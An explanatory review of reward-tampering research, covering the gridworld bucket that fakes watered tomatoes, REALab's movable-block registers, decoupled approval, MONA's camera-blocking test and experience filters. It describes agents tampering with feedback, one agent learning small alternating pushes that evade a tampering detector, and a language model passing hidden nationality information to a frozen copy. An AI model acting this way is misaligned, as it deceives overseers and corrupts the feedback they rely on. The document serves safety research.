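*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small test worlds laid out on grids, includes an early example. The agent waters tomato plants by walking onto them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The observed reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. A second score, which the agent never receives, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

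One square contains a bucket. Stepping onto it makes every tomato look watered, as if the agent had put the bucket over its head, but doesn't change the plants. An agent that stays there gets the maximum reward at every step, even though only about 22% of the plants that were wet at the start would still be wet after 50 steps.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants, which earned them a high observed reward but a low hidden score.

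*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the task into text and tested four language models on it without further training. The best possible totals were about 55 for observed reward and 15 for the hidden score. GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, a gap that suggests it spent time on the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both, so it evidently gained nothing from the bucket.

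The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so a model may have stepped on the bucket without pursuing a high score. Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating the goal in a boat race, but not in the bucket task. Stating it raised one model's hidden score in the race from −9.06 to 21.96. A different model reached 48.42 without being told the goal, which they take as evidence that capable models can infer the task. Neither result shows whether the models that stepped on the bucket were pursuing a high score.

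### Feedback carried by movable blocks

In DeepMind's REALab, tampering follows from the ordinary physics of a simulated 3D world, whereas the bucket works because programmers wrote a special rule for one square. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that most simulators send the reward to the learning algorithm through a channel outside the simulated world, where no action can affect it. REALab has no such channel, so the reward has to pass through a "register", a physical object in the simulated world whose position stores a number.

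The main type of register consists of two blocks, a base block and an offset block. To store a value $v$, the program places the offset block at a distance $v$ from the base block's original position, $b_0$. To read the value, it measures the distance from the base block's current position, $b$. If nothing has moved the offset block in the meantime, the reading is

$$o = (b_0 + v) - b = v + (b_0 - b).$$

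Suppose the base block starts at position 2 and the reward is 1. The program puts the offset block at 3, so the reading is 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 9, the reading becomes 7, but only until the program stores the next value and puts the block back. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −4, the reading also becomes 7, and every later reading will also be 6 too high.

Kumar and colleagues wanted both effects because people's feedback can change in both ways. For example, a personal assistant might influence one answer on a satisfaction survey or permanently change what its user wants.

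A program called the feedback provider acts as the supervisor and decides what to store in the register. It can use measurements such as the number of apples collected so far. Those measurements also pass through movable blocks, so the agent can corrupt both the information the supervisor receives and the supervisor's response.

In the main task, "Unlock Door", the agent sees the world in first person and collects apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 point each. A large apple is worth 10 and ends the episode, but it is behind a door that unlocks only when the agent stands on a sensor. The best plan is to collect the small apples before the large one, which the agent can do without touching the registers.

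The researchers detect tampering by comparing the number the program stored with the number the agent received. The simulated physics causes small differences even when nothing touches the blocks, so an episode counts as tampering only if the difference at some point exceeds 10, which is more than the value of the large apple.

### What the agents learned

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained several agents on this task for *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The table shows how often each agent tampered and its average true score. "Secure reward" means the agent received the true reward directly, although the blocks were still in the room.

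| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward through blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Standard, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent ignored the apples and went straight to the registers, where it moved the blocks. Its observed rewards were about 300 times those of the agent with a secure reward. The 78% figure is approximate because the rate varied by 20% across three training runs. The other agents' rates varied by less than 3% between two runs.

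The agent with a secure reward tampered in 6% of episodes, probably by accident, since it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. A tampering rate is hard to interpret without such a baseline. The decoupled policy-gradient agent also tampered in 6% of episodes, which is as low as could be expected of an agent that collects apples in the same room and isn't trained to avoid the blocks.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. The researchers reduced the agent's reward when the detector reported tampering, and ended the episode if it put the probability of tampering above 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that was not in its training data. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, that agent tampered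 without triggering the cut-off. As with the image judges that robots learned to exploit, accuracy on an existing policy did not show how well the detector would work on a policy trained against it.

Uesato and colleagues also trained agents to imitate a demonstrator. When the demonstrator's actions reached these agents through the blocks, the agents scored a quarter to a half as much as they did with secure feedback. They attribute most of this drop to random movements that displaced a block and garbled the demonstrations for the rest of the episode. Corrupted feedback can therefore greatly reduce performance even if the agent gains nothing by corrupting it.

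Agents learned to tamper only under some conditions. When the registers were too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to discover what moving the blocks would do, and the researchers had to adjust the distance. The approval-trained agents tampered only when their route to the apples took them past a register. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be more likely when a task requires contact with the source of feedback, such as when an assistant has to talk to the person who rates it.

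### Rating one action while carrying out another

The last four agents in the table learned from approval instead of reward. Approval is a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its later consequences, so the agent can choose the action with the highest expected rating at each step without planning ahead.

In ordinary approval training, the agent receives a rating for the action it carries out, so an action that pushes a block can raise its own rating. Decoupled approval prevents this by having the policy pick two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and the rating changes only the probability of the rated action.

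Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, which can be called "work" and "push". The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for pushing, but whenever the agent pushes, the reading goes up by 10. In ordinary approval training, working earns 1 and pushing earns 10, so the agent learns to push. Decoupled approval gives these readings:

| Action carried out | Action rated | True approval | Reading |
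|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Push | 0 | 0 |
| Push | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Push | Push | 0 | 10 |

If the agent pushes half the time, the average reading is 6 when the supervisor rates working and 5 when the supervisor rates pushing. If it pushes with probability $p$, the averages are $1 + 10p$ and $10p$. Pushing raises both by the same amount, so the average for working is always 1 higher, which is the true difference.

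The general proof uses the policy gradient, a standard rule for changing a policy in proportion to the feedback. Let $k$ be the rated action, $\delta$ its true approval and $C$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta + C)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[C]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so tampering has no effect on the average update. The second term factors only because the policy picks the two actions independently. In ordinary approval training, $C$ depends on $k$, and the term doesn't disappear.

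A single update can still go the wrong way. If the agent happens to push while the supervisor is rating pushing, the reading of 10 makes pushing more likely. These errors cancel out only over many steps, so a larger corruption makes learning noisier.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, needs a further correction. Suppose the agent pushes 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. The average readings for working and pushing are 10 and 9 in the first half, then 2 and 1 in the second, so working has the higher average in both halves. But 90% of the readings for pushing come from the first half, when all readings were high, and 90% of those for working come from the second. Over all of training, pushing therefore averages 8.2 and working only 2.8.

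Uesato and colleagues correct this by giving more weight to ratings of actions that the policy was unlikely to pick for rating. In the example, both halves then count equally, and the averages become 6 for working and 5 for pushing. They ran the two-action task 100 times with each method. With the correction, the estimates were higher for working during more than 80% of training in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with ordinary approval.

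### Assumptions and measured limits

Approval alone accounted for most of the fall in tampering. With policy gradients, the tampering rate was 78% for the standard agent, 18% with ordinary approval and 6% with decoupled approval. Decoupling hardly changed the true score, which was 13.4 without it and 13.7 with it. The approval agents also had an advantage over the standard agent, because their ratings came from a neural network already trained on the secure reward.

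Decoupling showed no benefit in a second task, Seek-Avoid. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while all the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3%, whether or not their ratings were decoupled. The network that supplied the ratings had learned to avoid tampering in this task. Decoupling made a clearer difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, where the researchers made the possible corruption larger than the rewards. The decoupled agent reached at least 80% of the supervisor's score in all of these worlds, and the ordinary approval agent did so in 35% of them.

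The proof requires tampering to add the same amount whichever action the supervisor is rating. Moving the base block meets this requirement because it adds $b_0 - b$ to any stored value. Carrying the offset block to a particular spot may not meet it, because the reading could then depend on where the agent put the block instead of on the rating.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action can raise the ratings for that action alone. Suppose pushing adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating pushing. The average reading is then 1 for working and $10p$ for pushing, where $p$ is the fraction of the time the agent pushes, so training favours pushing once $p$ exceeds 10%. Decoupling would still work if pushing started rare enough.

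The supervisor also has to rate actions accurately, including ones the agent doesn't carry out, so a person would have to imagine what each would lead to. The experiments used about 100 million steps, and a person giving one rating per second without a break would need more than three years to rate that many. The method would have to learn from far fewer ratings before people could supply them.

### Whether the worlds were built to produce the result

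Leike and colleagues consider the objection that these tests are unfair, since the agent's task is to maximise a number and the bucket raises it. They ask how an agent could know that the bucket isn't a device like a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. They reply that real objectives will also contain mistakes, and that they want methods that follow the spirit of an objective.

Kumar and colleagues note that when the designer can't choose what feedback an agent gets, it is unclear how an agent trained to maximise one reward should learn to maximise another. REALab avoids much of this problem by giving the designer that choice. The decoupled agent scored 13.7, so the apple task can be solved even when all the feedback passes through movable blocks, at least with an accurate supervisor.

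The researchers made tampering possible and put the register blocks where agents would find them, so the 78% can't be used to estimate how often a robot in a factory or a home would tamper. But the blocks were also in the room when the agent had a secure reward, and the rate was then 6%. Sending the reward through the blocks caused the large increase. An anecdote such as the Roomba's doesn't allow this kind of controlled comparison. No one programmed the small alternating pushes that got past the detector.

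Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test", a simple check that a method should pass before anyone relies on it. If a training method leads an agent to tamper with two blocks, that is a good reason not to trust the method where feedback is easier to influence. Passing is weaker evidence that a method can be trusted, because there are many more ways to tamper in the real world.

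### Blocking a camera

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied tampering that takes several steps to set up. In their "Camera Dropbox" world, the agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can put two boxes in the hole and score twice. The second point offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and episodes last at most 50, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward whenever it has time to do it.

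MONA trains an agent using only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so the agent gains nothing from blocking the camera to collect later rewards. Agents trained to consider rewards further ahead learned to block it, but the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result, with tampering rates of 91.5% for standard training and 0.0% for MONA with a perfect overseer.

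MONA doesn't prevent tampering that benefits an agent within a single step. REALab's ordinary approval agents, which also ignored later rewards, still moved a block when they were next to one. Decoupled approval is designed to prevent this kind of tampering.

The overseer's judgement also must not depend on what happens after the action. In another experiment, on loan decisions by language models, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based the judgement on the result. The trained model learned to pass the frozen copy hidden information about applicants' nationality, which it was supposed to leave out.

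### Filtering out suspicious experience

Another approach is to stop an agent from learning from its own tampering. Opryshko and colleagues, who built the simulated robots with faulty motion sensors, also trained a robot arm to reach a target. They added a hidden "button", a small region that gave the arm a bonus of 50 if it kept its tip there for 15 consecutive steps. Under standard training, the arm discovered the bonus once a target happened to appear in that region.

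One filter checks any reward that differs from what the agent's reward model predicts. It makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without. It then compares the two policies using the agent's existing estimates of what is valuable. If the policy trained with the experience scores lower, the filter discards the experience. Across seven tasks, agents with the filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

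In the tomato-watering task, the filter worked only with a simulation that tracked the real state of the plants regardless of the bucket. A robot would need some other reliable source of that information. The filter also needs initial data without tampering so the agent can learn what normal rewards look like. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after it had learned from those data worked as well as training on the true reward.

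### Counting tampering

Counts of tampering can be misleading. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents had to fetch a key and open a door in a small grid world, and got an internal reward for keeping simulated needs satisfied. They could also take a tampering action that could satisfy those needs without progress on the task. In all 80 training runs, they used it more than five times per episode. But the episodes lasted over 600 steps, and an agent choosing at random would use it about 91 times in 640 steps. The paper therefore warns that the count mostly reflects episode length. Task progress is more informative. The agents opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, although they fetched the key in 73–92%.

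*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared training with and without an action that let agents alter their own feedback. Agents learned to solve the task in all 20 runs without the action, but in only 4 of 20 with it. Early in training, they chose the action more often than chance, which suggests that the reward drew them to it and that learning did not suffer only because they had one more action to try.
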